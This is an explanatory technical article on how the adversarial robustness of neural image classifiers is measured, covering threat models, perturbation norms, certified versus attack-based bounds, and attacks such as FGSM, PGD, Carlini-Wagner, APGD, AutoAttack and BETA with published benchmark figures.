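# Evaluating the adversarial robustness of neural classifiers under white-box, transferred and varied attacks

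## Adversarial examples, threat models and robust accuracy

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning classifier to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately changes its inputs to make it fail. It matters wherever someone gains from a wrong answer, such as a spammer trying to get a message past a filter or a malware author trying to get a file past a scanner. It also matters to people with no attacker in mind, because a deliberate search for the worst input can find rare failures that random testing misses. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases, for which a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

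### What a classifier computes

A classifier is a function that takes an input x, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns one label from a fixed list. A neural network first computes one number, called a logit, for each label. The softmax function then turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to 1, which users read as probabilities. The network returns the label with the largest logit. The margin is the logit of the correct label minus the largest other logit, so a positive margin means a correct answer.

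The loss measures how badly the network's output fits the correct label. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct label. It is close to 0 when the network is confident and correct, and grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's parameters (its weights) and adjusts them to reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the input. This input gradient has one entry per pixel, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that pixel gets brighter.

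An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed, within stated limits, so that a classifier gets it wrong. Biggio, Corona and colleagues used gradients to get malicious PDF files past support vector machines and neural networks in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first published in 2013). Late in 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term for nearly invisible changes that fool deep image networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Goodfellow describes the two papers as concurrent work in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018).

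Adversarial changes cause far more errors than random noise. Szegedy and colleagues compared the two on MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Adversarial changes with an average size of 0.065 per pixel made one small network misread every image. Gaussian noise of size 0.3, more than four times as large, caused errors on only 4.3% of them.

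### The threat model

A threat model is a description of what the attacker wants, knows and may change. Carlini and colleagues point out that without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

An untargeted attack tries to make the classifier output any wrong label, while a targeted attack tries to produce a particular one. Untargeted attacks are easier, since every targeted success also counts as an untargeted one. Some wrong labels are much easier to reach than others, so targeted results need to specify how the target was chosen. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) reports separate results for a random target, the easiest target and the hardest. In malware detection, the only attacks that matter may be those that get malicious software classified as benign.

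A white-box attacker knows the target model's parameters and gradients, while a black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs or has no access to it at all. Biggio and colleagues already described an attacker without access who knows the type of classifier and the form of its inputs, gathers similar data, trains a substitute and attacks that. The substitute is now called a surrogate model, and a transfer attack is one computed on the surrogate and applied unchanged to the target model. Evaluators usually assume white-box access, following Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography that a defence should hold even when the attacker knows how it works.

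The allowed changes usually take the form of a budget. The attacker adds a perturbation δ to the input, and the size of δ, in a stated norm, may not exceed ε. For p of 1 or more the general formula is

‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

and the literature uses four cases. The ℓ0 case is a plain count and only loosely a norm; ℓ∞ is the limit as p grows.

| Norm | What it measures | What a budget allows on an image |
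|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | Number of pixels changed | A few pixels, each altered as much as the attacker likes |
| ℓ1 | Sum of the absolute changes | A fixed total, concentrated on a few pixels or spread over many |
| ℓ2 | Euclidean length of the change | Slight changes everywhere, or larger ones in a small area |
| ℓ∞ | Largest change to any one value | A shift of up to ε in every pixel at once |

A value of ε is only meaningful if the norm is specified. Changing one greyscale pixel from 0 (black) to 1 (white) has size 1 in the ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, but shifting all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 0.1 has size 784 in ℓ0, 78.4 in ℓ1, 2.8 in ℓ2 and 0.1 in ℓ∞.

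Evaluators pick ε small enough that the true label should stay the same, and benchmarks fix standard values so that results are comparable. Evaluators don't claim that these norms capture what people see. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, call robustness to small ℓp changes "necessary but not sufficient". Carlini and colleagues concede that the setting is highly limited, but argue that a model which fails there will almost certainly fail under more realistic threats too. That inference is safest for images. Biggio and colleagues note that an attacker cannot freely delete content from a malicious PDF, though adding content is possible. A small ball around such a file's features may therefore include files that cannot be built and exclude heavily padded files that are easy to build.

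### Robust accuracy

Write C(x) for the label that the classifier gives to x, and Δ for the set of allowed perturbations. On n test inputs xᵢ with correct labels yᵢ,

robust accuracy = (1/n) × the number of inputs i for which C(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every δ in Δ.

An input counts toward robust accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly under every perturbation δ in Δ. Since Δ includes δ = 0 (no change), any input the model already misclassifies counts as an error, so robust accuracy can never exceed ordinary accuracy.

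Attack success rate differs from accuracy under attack, and its denominator varies between papers. Some papers report it only over inputs that the model originally classifies correctly, while others count any change of label as a success. If a model classifies 90% of inputs correctly and an attack flips half of those, the success rate is 50% under the first convention, while accuracy under attack is 45%.

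The formula covers every allowed change, regardless of what the attacker knows or how they found it. In practice, the attacker's knowledge matters only because it affects how well they can search Δ.

### Why nobody can compute it exactly

Determining exactly whether a network is robust around a single input requires a statement about every point in a ball with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, which testing points one by one cannot establish. The alternative is to reason about the network's structure, but the number of cases grows exponentially. Many networks use the ReLU function, which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with 0. For a fixed pattern of on and off ReLU nodes, the network is linear and the question is easy to answer. But Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) explain in *Reluplex* that n nodes give up to 2ⁿ such patterns. The aircraft collision-avoidance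 networks in their experiments had 300 ReLU nodes each, giving up to about 10⁹⁰ patterns.

Katz and colleagues also proved that checking even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete. One run of the network is enough to check a proposed adversarial example, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) classifies the opposite task, proving that every input in a region gives an acceptable output, as co-NP-complete for ReLU networks. Wurm also cites a proof by Soltanalian that, under a complexity assumption most theorists accept, exact verification stays hard on average after small random noise is added to every weight. This suggests that the hard cases don't depend on unusual weights.

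These results concern worst cases, but exact verifiers succeed on many real networks. Katz and colleagues proved several properties of the collision-avoidance networks because their search could ignore most of the on-off choices. When a verifier runs out of time, the result is "unknown". *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) allowed 45 seconds of search per query and reports timeouts on about 1% of cases for handwritten digits and 5% for TaxiNet, an aircraft-taxiing task. Size remains the obstacle, and *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that networks of more than a few million neurons are difficult to verify in practice.

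### Upper bounds from attacks, lower bounds from certificates

Exact robust accuracy is usually infeasible to compute, so researchers bound it from above and below. Anyone can confirm an adversarial example by running it and seeing the wrong label, but a failed attack doesn't prove that none exists, because a better search might have found one. The share of inputs that survive an attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy.

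A certificate is a proof, for one input, that no allowed change alters the label. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) states the condition in logits: the correct label's logit must stay above every other throughout the ball. Verifiers that are too slow to find the smallest margin exactly compute a value that it cannot fall below, and if that value is positive the proof is complete. If it is negative, the input may be vulnerable or the estimate may simply be too pessimistic. The share of correctly labelled inputs with a certificate is a lower bound:

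certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

Suppose a model labels 90 of 100 test images correctly, an attack flips 35 of those 90, and a verifier certifies 30. Robust accuracy on the 100 images is between 30% and 55%, because the attack did not flip the other 25 correctly labeled images and the verifier did not certify them.

Either bound can be very loose. Defensive distillation, an early defence, cut the success rate of the attacks then in use from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner built stronger attacks that succeeded on every image they tried. Certificates can instead underestimate robustness. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that complete verifiers need exponential time, while faster, incomplete ones lose too much precision on deep networks. Croce and colleagues found certified bounds so pessimistic, especially for models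 trained without regard to certification, that their benchmark reports only attacks. This is sensible for ranking many models, but it makes the published scores upper bounds on robust accuracy. Even a certificate applies only to a specific input and Δ, so it does not cover new images or changes outside the budget.

### A worked example

For a linear classifier, the worst-case perturbation has a formula, and the two bounds are equal. The classifier computes a score w·x + b and answers +1 when the score is positive and −1 when it is negative. As an example, let w = (1, −2, 3), and take an input with true label +1 and score 0.5, which is its margin. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ at every x, because the gradient of the score is always w.

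An ℓ∞ attacker with ε = 0.1 can move each coordinate by up to 0.1. The attacker lowers the score most by moving each coordinate the full 0.1 against the sign of its weight, which gives δ = (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1). The score falls by 0.1 × (1 + 2 + 3) = 0.6, which is ε times the ℓ1 norm of w. This takes it from 0.5 to −0.1, so the predicted label changes.

An ℓ2 attacker with the same ε must keep the Euclidean length of δ within 0.1. The most effective perturbation points directly opposite to w and lowers the score by ε times the ℓ2 norm of w, which is 0.1 × √14 ≈ 0.374. This leaves a margin of about 0.126, so the label does not change. No ℓ2 attack within this budget can lower the score further, because the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the change in score to the length of w times the length of δ. The smallest budget that reaches the decision boundary is about 0.083 in ℓ∞ and 0.134 in ℓ2.

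The effect of an ℓ∞ perturbation on a linear model's score grows with the number of inputs. With n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, a worst-case perturbation of size ε moves the score by εmn, so many changes too small to see can add up to a large one. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed this on a linear model trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, whose error rose from 1.6% to 99% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25. They argued that deep networks fail for the same reason, since designers keep them close to linear to make training easier. In a deep network the input gradient takes the place of the weight vector w, but it varies from point to point, so a single step may not find the worst perturbation. Projected gradient descent (PGD) and AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, therefore search repeatedly.

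### Defences, and what one measurement leaves open

Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples generated against it as it learns. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem, with θ for the parameters, L for the loss and E for the average over the data:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

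The attack approximates the inner maximum, and training minimizes the resulting loss. A small worst-case loss would guarantee robustness within Δ, but the attack may not find the worst case, so training does not prove that the model is robust. Purification tries to remove the perturbation from an input before classifying it, without changing the classifier.

With either defence, a score from one white-box attack does not establish whether the model also resists transferred attacks. In principle, transferred attacks can add nothing, because a transferred change within the budget is already in Δ. They were weaker than white-box attacks in early tests by Mądry and colleagues, where a model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, kept 46% accuracy under the strongest white-box attack and over 64% under transfer. If a transferred attack lowers accuracy more than the white-box attack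 does, the white-box search missed failures and its score was too high.

Robustness to one family of attacks does not necessarily extend to others. In the worked example, the same input withstood attack under one norm but failed under another at the same ε. Adversarial training optimises for the Δ its designer chose, and *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (2019), a survey, notes that training on adversarial examples gives no guarantee against new kinds of attack.

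Every bound above applies to one fixed set of weights. The weights change throughout training, and again when someone fine-tunes the model for a new task or compresses it to run on a smaller device, so robustness at one stage may not last to the next.

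## How white-box attacks search for adversarial examples

A white-box attacker has the target model's weights and can compute how any number derived from its output changes with each pixel. The attacker chooses which number to raise or lower, and how to change the image while staying within the perturbation budget ε. Most attacks fix ε and search for any error within it, while minimum-norm attacks search for the smallest change that causes an error.

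### FGSM: one signed step

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes the image once:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

The sign function keeps only the sign of each entry of the input gradient, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly ε. To target a particular wrong label t, the attacker instead lowers the loss for t, with x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, t)). Both versions need only one backward pass through the network. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review, notes that this speed suits adversarial training, which requires huge numbers of adversarial examples.

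FGSM finds the worst ℓ∞ perturbation exactly for a linear classifier with two labels and approximates it for deep networks. The approximation works well enough against undefended models. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM to make an undefended network misclassify 89.4% of the digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% when it was wrong.

FGSM is a poor measure of robustness. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, cites tests on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes, in which the error rate under FGSM stayed between 63% and 69% as ε rose from 2 to 32. A larger ε allows every change that a smaller one does, so a good search should have found many more errors with a sixteenfold increase. FGSM always moves by the full ε, and the gradient at the starting point is a poor guide to the loss that far away.

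Training a network against FGSM makes FGSM much worse at finding adversarial examples. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) trained a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples with ε = 8/255. The trained network classified 94.22% of FGSM images correctly, but only 75.43% of unchanged images. Robust accuracy cannot exceed accuracy on unchanged images, so FGSM was missing adversarial examples. An attack that took ten smaller steps cut the network's accuracy to 1.49%.

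### PGD: repeated steps and projection

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = P( x⁽ᵏ⁾ + η · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x⁽ᵏ⁾, y)) )

Here η is the step size, and P is the projection, which moves the image to the nearest point that the budget and the valid pixel range allow. Under an ℓ∞ budget, P clips each pixel separately. For example, with a budget of 8 and a step size of 2, a pixel with value 100 on the 0–255 scale goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108 if the gradient keeps the same sign. The next step would take it to 110, but P returns it to 108. If the sign then flips, the pixel moves back to 106, which FGSM could not have reached. Under an ℓ2 budget, the attacker steps along the gradient scaled to unit length, and P shrinks the total change whenever its length exceeds ε.

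The search can start at the original image or at a random point within the budget. When Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from many random starts, the runs ended at similarly high losses. According to *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), they concluded that PGD reliably approximates the worst case for any attack that uses only gradients. They extrapolated this from the networks they tried, and in later tests PGD missed most of the errors on some models.

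Most adversarial training also uses PGD to generate its examples. Mądry and colleagues justify this with Danskin's theorem, which implies that a training step computed at the worst perturbation reduces the worst-case loss. The theorem requires the true worst perturbation and a smooth loss, but PGD may not find that perturbation, and the loss of a ReLU network may not be smooth.

Robey and colleagues ran several attacks on the same CIFAR-10 networks, and the accuracy that remained depended on the attack. APGD is a version of PGD that sets the step size automatically.

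| Training, and checkpoint tested | No attack | FGSM | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 40 steps | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, best checkpoint | 81.96 | 94.26 | 42.64 | 42.66 | 41.56 |
| FGSM, last checkpoint | 75.43 | 94.22 | 1.49 | 1.62 | 0.00 |
| PGD, best checkpoint | 83.71 | 51.98 | 46.74 | 45.91 | 44.36 |
| PGD, last checkpoint | 83.21 | 47.39 | 39.90 | 39.45 | 42.62 |

The more elaborate attack usually gives the lower accuracy. The last row is an exception, with plain PGD about three points below APGD, which is a reason to run more than one attack.

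### Step size, iterations and restarts

No single step size works for every model. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran PGD on dozens of published defences with three step sizes. The figures below are the percentage accuracies of four CIFAR-10 models under these attacks at ε = 8/255. "Free" adversarial training is a variant of the standard method that needs less computation, feature scattering generates its training examples without labels, and the fourth defence pushes the network's internal representations of different classes apart.

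| Defence | Step ε/10 | Step ε/4 | Step 2ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 44.93 | 44.83 | 46.46 |
| "Free" adversarial training | 44.45 | 45.60 | 48.83 |
| Feature scattering | 67.38 | 66.79 | 57.31 |
| Separated representations | 17.04 | 13.79 | 4.39 |

Using steps of ε/10 instead of 2ε would have overstated the accuracy of feature scattering by ten points, but 2ε was the worst choice for the first two models. Steps of 2ε cross the whole allowed range, so PGD becomes somewhat like a random search guided by gradients. Croce and Hein suspect that these large steps work best where a defence has made the loss surface too irregular for ordinary gradient ascent.

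The number of iterations is a bad guide to the strength of an attack, because running more of them can add little. In runs of 1,000 iterations on adversarially trained models, Croce and Hein saw the loss level off after a few steps unless the step size was extremely small, and the small steps did not produce a better final result. Robey and colleagues found that going from 10 to 40 steps lowered the accuracy of the best PGD-trained checkpoint by only 0.83 points.

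Restarts repeat the search from new random points, and the evaluator counts an image as broken if any run succeeds, so restarts can lower the measured accuracy but not raise it. But every figure in the step-size table includes five restarts of 100 iterations, so restarts did not make up for a badly chosen step size.

### Carlini–Wagner: the smallest change that works

Szegedy and colleagues had searched for small perturbations by minimising a weighted sum of the squared size of the change and the loss for a target label. Carlini and Wagner kept this structure but compared several replacements for the loss, and found that the choice made a dramatic difference. For a target label t, the basic form of their ℓ2 attack solves

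minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · max( maxᵢ≠ₜ zᵢ − z_t, 0 )

where the z are the logits for x + δ. The second term is positive while some other label still beats t and drops to zero once t wins, after which the search only tries to shrink δ. The constant c sets the exchange rate between the two terms. If c is too small, the search leaves the image almost unchanged and the label never flips, while a large c produces a needlessly big change. The attacker therefore repeats the whole optimisation with different values of c, and this makes the attack slow.

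On undefended models, the method found smaller changes than earlier attacks in every comparison Carlini and Wagner ran. In one extreme case, they fooled an ImageNet network by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

A minimum-norm attack reports the size of the change it needed to fool the classifier on each image, instead of only whether it succeeded. An image that the attack breaks with a change of length 0.3 counts as broken at every ℓ2 budget of 0.3 or more, so one run gives an upper bound on robust accuracy at every budget. Ensembles of minimum-norm attacks use these distances to plot robust accuracy across budgets.

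### Why the loss matters

PGD usually maximises cross-entropy, which in terms of the logits is −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Its input gradient is

(p_y − 1) ∇z_y + Σᵢ≠ᵧ pᵢ ∇zᵢ

where the p are the softmax probabilities. If the network is almost certain of the correct label, p_y is near 1, the other probabilities are near 0, and every term in the gradient is tiny.

Suppose a network with three labels outputs logits (10, 6, 2), and the first label is correct. The softmax gives probabilities of about 0.982, 0.018 and 0.0003, and the gradient is small but usable. Multiplying all the network's logits by 100 changes none of its predictions, because the largest logit stays the largest. But the second probability is now about e⁻⁴⁰⁰, or 10⁻¹⁷⁴, and the smallest positive number that single-precision arithmetic can hold is around 10⁻⁴⁵. The computer therefore rounds that probability to zero and p_y to exactly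 1. The gradient and its sign are then exactly zero, so PGD does not move.

Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 defence for which almost every entry of the gradient was zero, and PGD on cross-entropy hardly worked. When they divided the logits by a constant, the same attack found far more errors. This is a simple case of gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist but the gradients don't help an attack find them.

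The margin loss associated with Carlini and Wagner, −z_y + maxᵢ≠ᵧ zᵢ, is the margin with its sign reversed and avoids the softmax. In the example it is −4, and −400 after the multiplication, so its gradient does not vanish but still depends on the scale of the logits. Croce and Hein proposed dividing that scale out, in what they call the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss:

DLR(x, y) = −( z_y − maxᵢ≠ᵧ zᵢ ) / ( z_π₁ − z_π₃ )

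Here z_π₁ is the largest logit and z_π₃ the third largest. The loss is −(10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = −0.5 for the logits (10, 6, 2) and −400/800 = −0.5 for (1000, 600, 200), so multiplying the logits by 100 doesn't change it. Adding a constant to all the logits doesn't change it either. The loss lies between −1 and 0 when the classifier's answer is correct and is positive when it is wrong. In the first example, it would be +0.5 if the correct label had the logit 6 and another label had 10. The loss is undefined for a two-label classifier, such as a malware detector, because the formula uses the third-largest logit.

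Aiming at a target label t calls for a different denominator:

Targeted DLR = −( z_y − z_t ) / ( z_π₁ − (z_π₃ + z_π₄)/2 )

With the original denominator, if the target class ranks third, the loss for any correctly classified image is −(z_π₁ − z_π₃)/(z_π₁ − z_π₃) = −1. Because this value is constant, its gradient is zero and gives the attack no direction to follow.

In the comparison of losses across models, attacks with the margin loss left accuracy up to 21 points higher than attacks with DLR on one model, and never more than 5 points lower on any model. The choice of loss made little difference for models trained against ℓ2 attacks. Cross-entropy worked best against defences that add randomness to the network. Such a network may misclassify an input on one run and classify it correctly on the next, and maximising cross-entropy keeps lowering the probability of the correct label after the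 first error.

### APGD: a step size that adjusts itself

Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD (APGD) so that the evaluator chooses only the number of iterations. It starts with a large step of 2ε to explore, then shrinks the step as the search continues.

Each update has two parts. APGD first computes the point z⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ that an ordinary PGD step would reach, and then mixes in momentum, meaning a share of the previous move:

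x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = P( x⁽ᵏ⁾ + 0.75 (z⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ − x⁽ᵏ⁾) + 0.25 (x⁽ᵏ⁾ − x⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾) )

The momentum steadies the early search, when large steps would otherwise throw the image back and forth. (Momentum has another use in attacks designed to transfer between models.)

At fixed checkpoints APGD decides whether to halve the step. In a run of 100 iterations the checkpoints fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the exploration phase is long and later adjustments come closer together. APGD halves the step in either of two situations:

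- Fewer than 75% of the updates since the last checkpoint raised the loss. At the first checkpoint, this means fewer than 17 of 22.
- The step size was not reduced at the last checkpoint, and the best loss found so far has not improved since then.

After halving the step size, APGD resumes from the best point it has found, because smaller steps keep the search close to where it resumes. If it halved the step size at each of the first seven checkpoints, it would end with a step size of ε/64.

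Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD, using three step sizes with or without momentum, on 43 models trained against ℓ∞ attacks. APGD reduced accuracy further than the best of the six on 32 models with cross-entropy, 37 with the margin loss and 35 with DLR. The average improvement over the best fixed setting was modest, lowering accuracy from 54.84% to 54.00% with cross-entropy and from 50.47% to 48.53% with DLR. These averages understate APGD's practical advantage, because an evaluator testing a new defence doesn't know in advance which fixed step size is best.

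### AutoAttack: four attacks in sequence

AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings, so two people evaluating the same model should get nearly the same result. The first attack is APGD on cross-entropy, with one run of 100 iterations.

The second is APGD on the targeted DLR loss. It runs 100 iterations for each of nine target labels, which are the wrong labels with the highest scores on the original image. CIFAR-10 has only nine wrong labels for each image, but ImageNet has 999. Croce and Hein compared this attack with untargeted APGD on the DLR loss, using CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 classes) and ImageNet. The targeted attack left lower accuracy in 35 of 36 cases. In the most extreme case, accuracy was 35.93% under the targeted attack and 48.41% under the untargeted one. Some of the advantage may come from computing time, because the targeted attack had nine runs per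 image and the untargeted one had five restarts.

The third attack, a targeted version of the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), is a minimum-norm attack. For a linear classifier, a formula gives the distance from an input to the decision boundary. In the ℓ2 norm, this distance is the margin divided by the length of the weight vector. FAB treats the boundary between the correct label and the target as flat near the current image, uses the formula to move towards it, and repeats because the real boundary curves. The untargeted version computes a gradient for every label at each iteration, which takes too much computation for datasets with many classes. The targeted version uses nine targets, so the amount of computation does not depend on the number of classes.

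The fourth is Square Attack, a black-box attack that uses no gradients, so it can succeed where a defence has made gradients useless. It changes a randomly placed square of pixels, runs the network, and keeps the change if it moves the loss in the intended direction. It repeats this with squares that get smaller over time and stops after 5,000 tries.

An image counts as broken once any of the four attacks succeeds, so each later attack needs to run only on the images that survived the earlier ones. The adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues correctly classifies 8,714 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and 4,475 of these survive APGD on cross-entropy. The other three attacks together break 71 of those, for a final accuracy of 44.04%. On the feature-scattering model, 6,442 images survive the first attack and only 3,664 survive all four.

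Croce and Hein's figures for five of their test cases show that different attacks fail on different models. Each of the four middle columns gives the model's accuracy, in percent, after one attack was run alone on all the images. One defence replaces cross-entropy with a different training loss. Another, k-winners-take-all, switches off all but the strongest responses in each layer, so the output jumps when the input changes slightly.

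| Defence | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | Targeted FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack | Published claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Adversarial training, MNIST | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 | 89.62 |
| Feature scattering, CIFAR-10 | 64.42 | 37.29 | 38.48 | 59.12 | 36.64 | 60.6 |
| Different training loss, CIFAR-10 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
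| k-winners-take-all, CIFAR-10 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

Changing the loss from cross-entropy to targeted DLR reduced the fourth model's accuracy under attack from 89.48% to zero. On the fifth model, FAB found no adversarial examples, and Square Attack outperformed all the gradient-based attacks. Targeted APGD was the most dependable of the four attacks, never more than 12 points worse than the best attack on the same model. The largest gaps for the others were 59 points for FAB, 70 for Square Attack and 89 for APGD on cross-entropy.

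### How far AutoAttack lowered published claims

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic models, 43 of them trained against ℓ∞ attacks and 6 against ℓ2 attacks. It gave a lower accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one. The reduction exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for 8. The largest reduction was for an MNIST defence, from the reported 64.25% to zero.

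The typical correction was much smaller, with a median reduction of about 3.9 points across the 49 models. Most networks with standard adversarial training lost between 2 and 6 points. Sampling can also account for part of a small difference, because some of the original papers tested only a subset of the images. The large reductions were mostly on defences that departed from standard adversarial training, several of which had been reported to beat it. The reported robust accuracy was 60.6% for feature scattering and 47.04% for the model of Mądry and colleagues. AutoAttack reversed the ranking, lowering the figures to 36.64% and 44.04% respectively.

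The only claimed robust accuracy that AutoAttack did not lower was 52.81%, for a defence on which AutoAttack measured 52.84%. The original evaluation of that defence used PGD with 180 restarts of 200 iterations each, or 36,000 gradient steps for an image that survived every restart. Plain PGD can thus match AutoAttack on some models if it is run with enough restarts and iterations.

Croce and Hein also tested AutoAttack on nine randomised defences, whose outputs for the same input can vary between runs. They averaged 20 gradients at each step to smooth out the randomness. They left out FAB because the adversarial examples it finds lie so close to the decision boundary that a slight variation in the network can make it classify them correctly again. AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than claimed for all nine defences, by more than 10 percentage points for seven of them. For one, the figure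 fell from 47.6% to 9.92%.

These upper bounds vary in how close they come to the true robust accuracy. The designers of one MNIST model trained it for certification and proved that its robust accuracy was at least 93.32%. AutoAttack lowered its accuracy to 93.96%, so that bound is at most 0.64 points too high. The bound for k-winners-take-all was loose. When Croce and Hein gave Square Attack 10,000 queries and 10 restarts, accuracy on a sample of 500 images fell to 8.0%, less than half the accuracy measured with AutoAttack. They recommend AutoAttack only as a minimum test for a new defence. An adaptive attack, designed for the particular defence, may lower accuracy further.

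### The objection to surrogate losses, and BETA

Whether the label changes is a yes-or-no quantity with no useful gradient, so attacks maximise a smoother quantity called a surrogate loss (unrelated to surrogate models). Robey and colleagues argue that this substitution is sound for training but not for attacks. Cross-entropy, suitably scaled, is an upper bound on the classification error. Minimising it in training therefore lowers a limit on the error, but maximising it in an attack raises that limit without necessarily increasing the error.

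An attack that maximises cross-entropy can rank an input that the network still classifies correctly above one that it misclassifies, though only the second is of use to the attacker. For example, if a network with 1,000 labels gives the correct label a probability of 0.11% and every other label slightly less, its answer is right, but the cross-entropy is 6.8. The cross-entropy is only 0.7 when the network wrongly chooses a rival label by giving it 51% and the correct label 49%.

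Robey and colleagues also give an example in which an attack finds the highest possible loss but misses an adversarial example. A linear classifier with two inputs and three labels has the logits (−x₂, −x₁, x₁). At the point (0, −1) they are (1, 0, 0), and the first label is correct. The attacker has an ℓ2 budget of 0.8. Cross-entropy is highest when the attacker uses the whole budget to raise x₂, which gives the logits (0.2, 0, 0) and a loss of about 0.97, but the classifier still picks the correct label. Raising both coordinates by about 0.57 instead gives (0.43, −0.57, 0.57), and the classifier picks the third label. The loss there is only about 0.92, because raising the third logit lowers the second. Random restarts would lead to the same point, since the loss has only one peak within the budget.

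Robey and colleagues' alternative, the Best Targeted Attack (BETA), maximises the difference zⱼ − z_y for each wrong label j in turn, then keeps the perturbation that achieved the largest difference. They prove that if the search finds the true maximum for every label, a positive value gives an adversarial example and a negative one means that none exists within the budget. On a deep network, no gradient method is guaranteed to find the true maximum, so a negative value does not rule out an adversarial example.

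The objection applies to only part of AutoAttack. It holds for APGD on cross-entropy, but AutoAttack's targeted APGD already tries one wrong label at a time, using a loss that turns positive when that label overtakes the correct one. This loss, the targeted DLR loss, has the same sign as the difference BETA maximises. Croce and Hein had already pointed out that the maximum of the margin loss is positive whenever an adversarial example exists. BETA adds a proof and a simpler procedure that an off-the-shelf optimiser can run.

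Robey and colleagues compared the attacks on nine of the most robust CIFAR-10 models then available, at ε = 8/255. They ran BETA and targeted APGD for 30 steps each, and AutoAttack for its usual 100 steps per run. Accuracy was 0.03 to 0.17 points higher under BETA than under AutoAttack, a difference of 3 to 17 of the 10,000 test images. On the most robust model, accuracy was 70.78% under BETA, 70.75% under targeted APGD and 70.69% under AutoAttack. BETA was 5.11 times faster than AutoAttack on average.

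Robey and colleagues describe this as matching AutoAttack, which is fair for most purposes, although BETA was slightly weaker on all nine models. Targeted APGD with the same 30 steps did at least as well as BETA on all of them, so there is no sign here that BETA's objective finds errors that targeted DLR misses. The time BETA saves may come mostly from running fewer steps and fewer attacks. All nine models were also adversarially trained networks on which gradients work well. Because BETA depends on gradients, a defence like k-winners-take-all could well defeat it, whereas AutoAttack also includes Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients.

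### What an attack costs

A query is one run of the target model on one input. Square Attack needs only queries, so an outsider who can see the model's scores could carry it out. A gradient step takes more computation because the attacker has to run the network forward and then backward, and the backward pass requires the weights. The table gives the approximate computation for one CIFAR-10 image if the attack runs to the end.

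| Attack | Settings | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | One step | 1 | 1 |
| PGD | 40 steps, one start | 40 | 40 |
| PGD | 100 steps, five starts | 500 | 500 |
| BETA | 30 steps for each of nine labels | 270 | 270 |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 100 steps | 100 | 100 |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 100 steps for each of nine labels | 900 | 900 |
| Square Attack | 5,000 queries | 5,000 | 0 |

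Targeted FAB adds another 900 iterations, each slower than a step of APGD. AutoAttack therefore needs more than 6,000 forward passes for an image on which every attack fails, but at most about 100 for one on which the first attack succeeds, so robust models take longer to evaluate.

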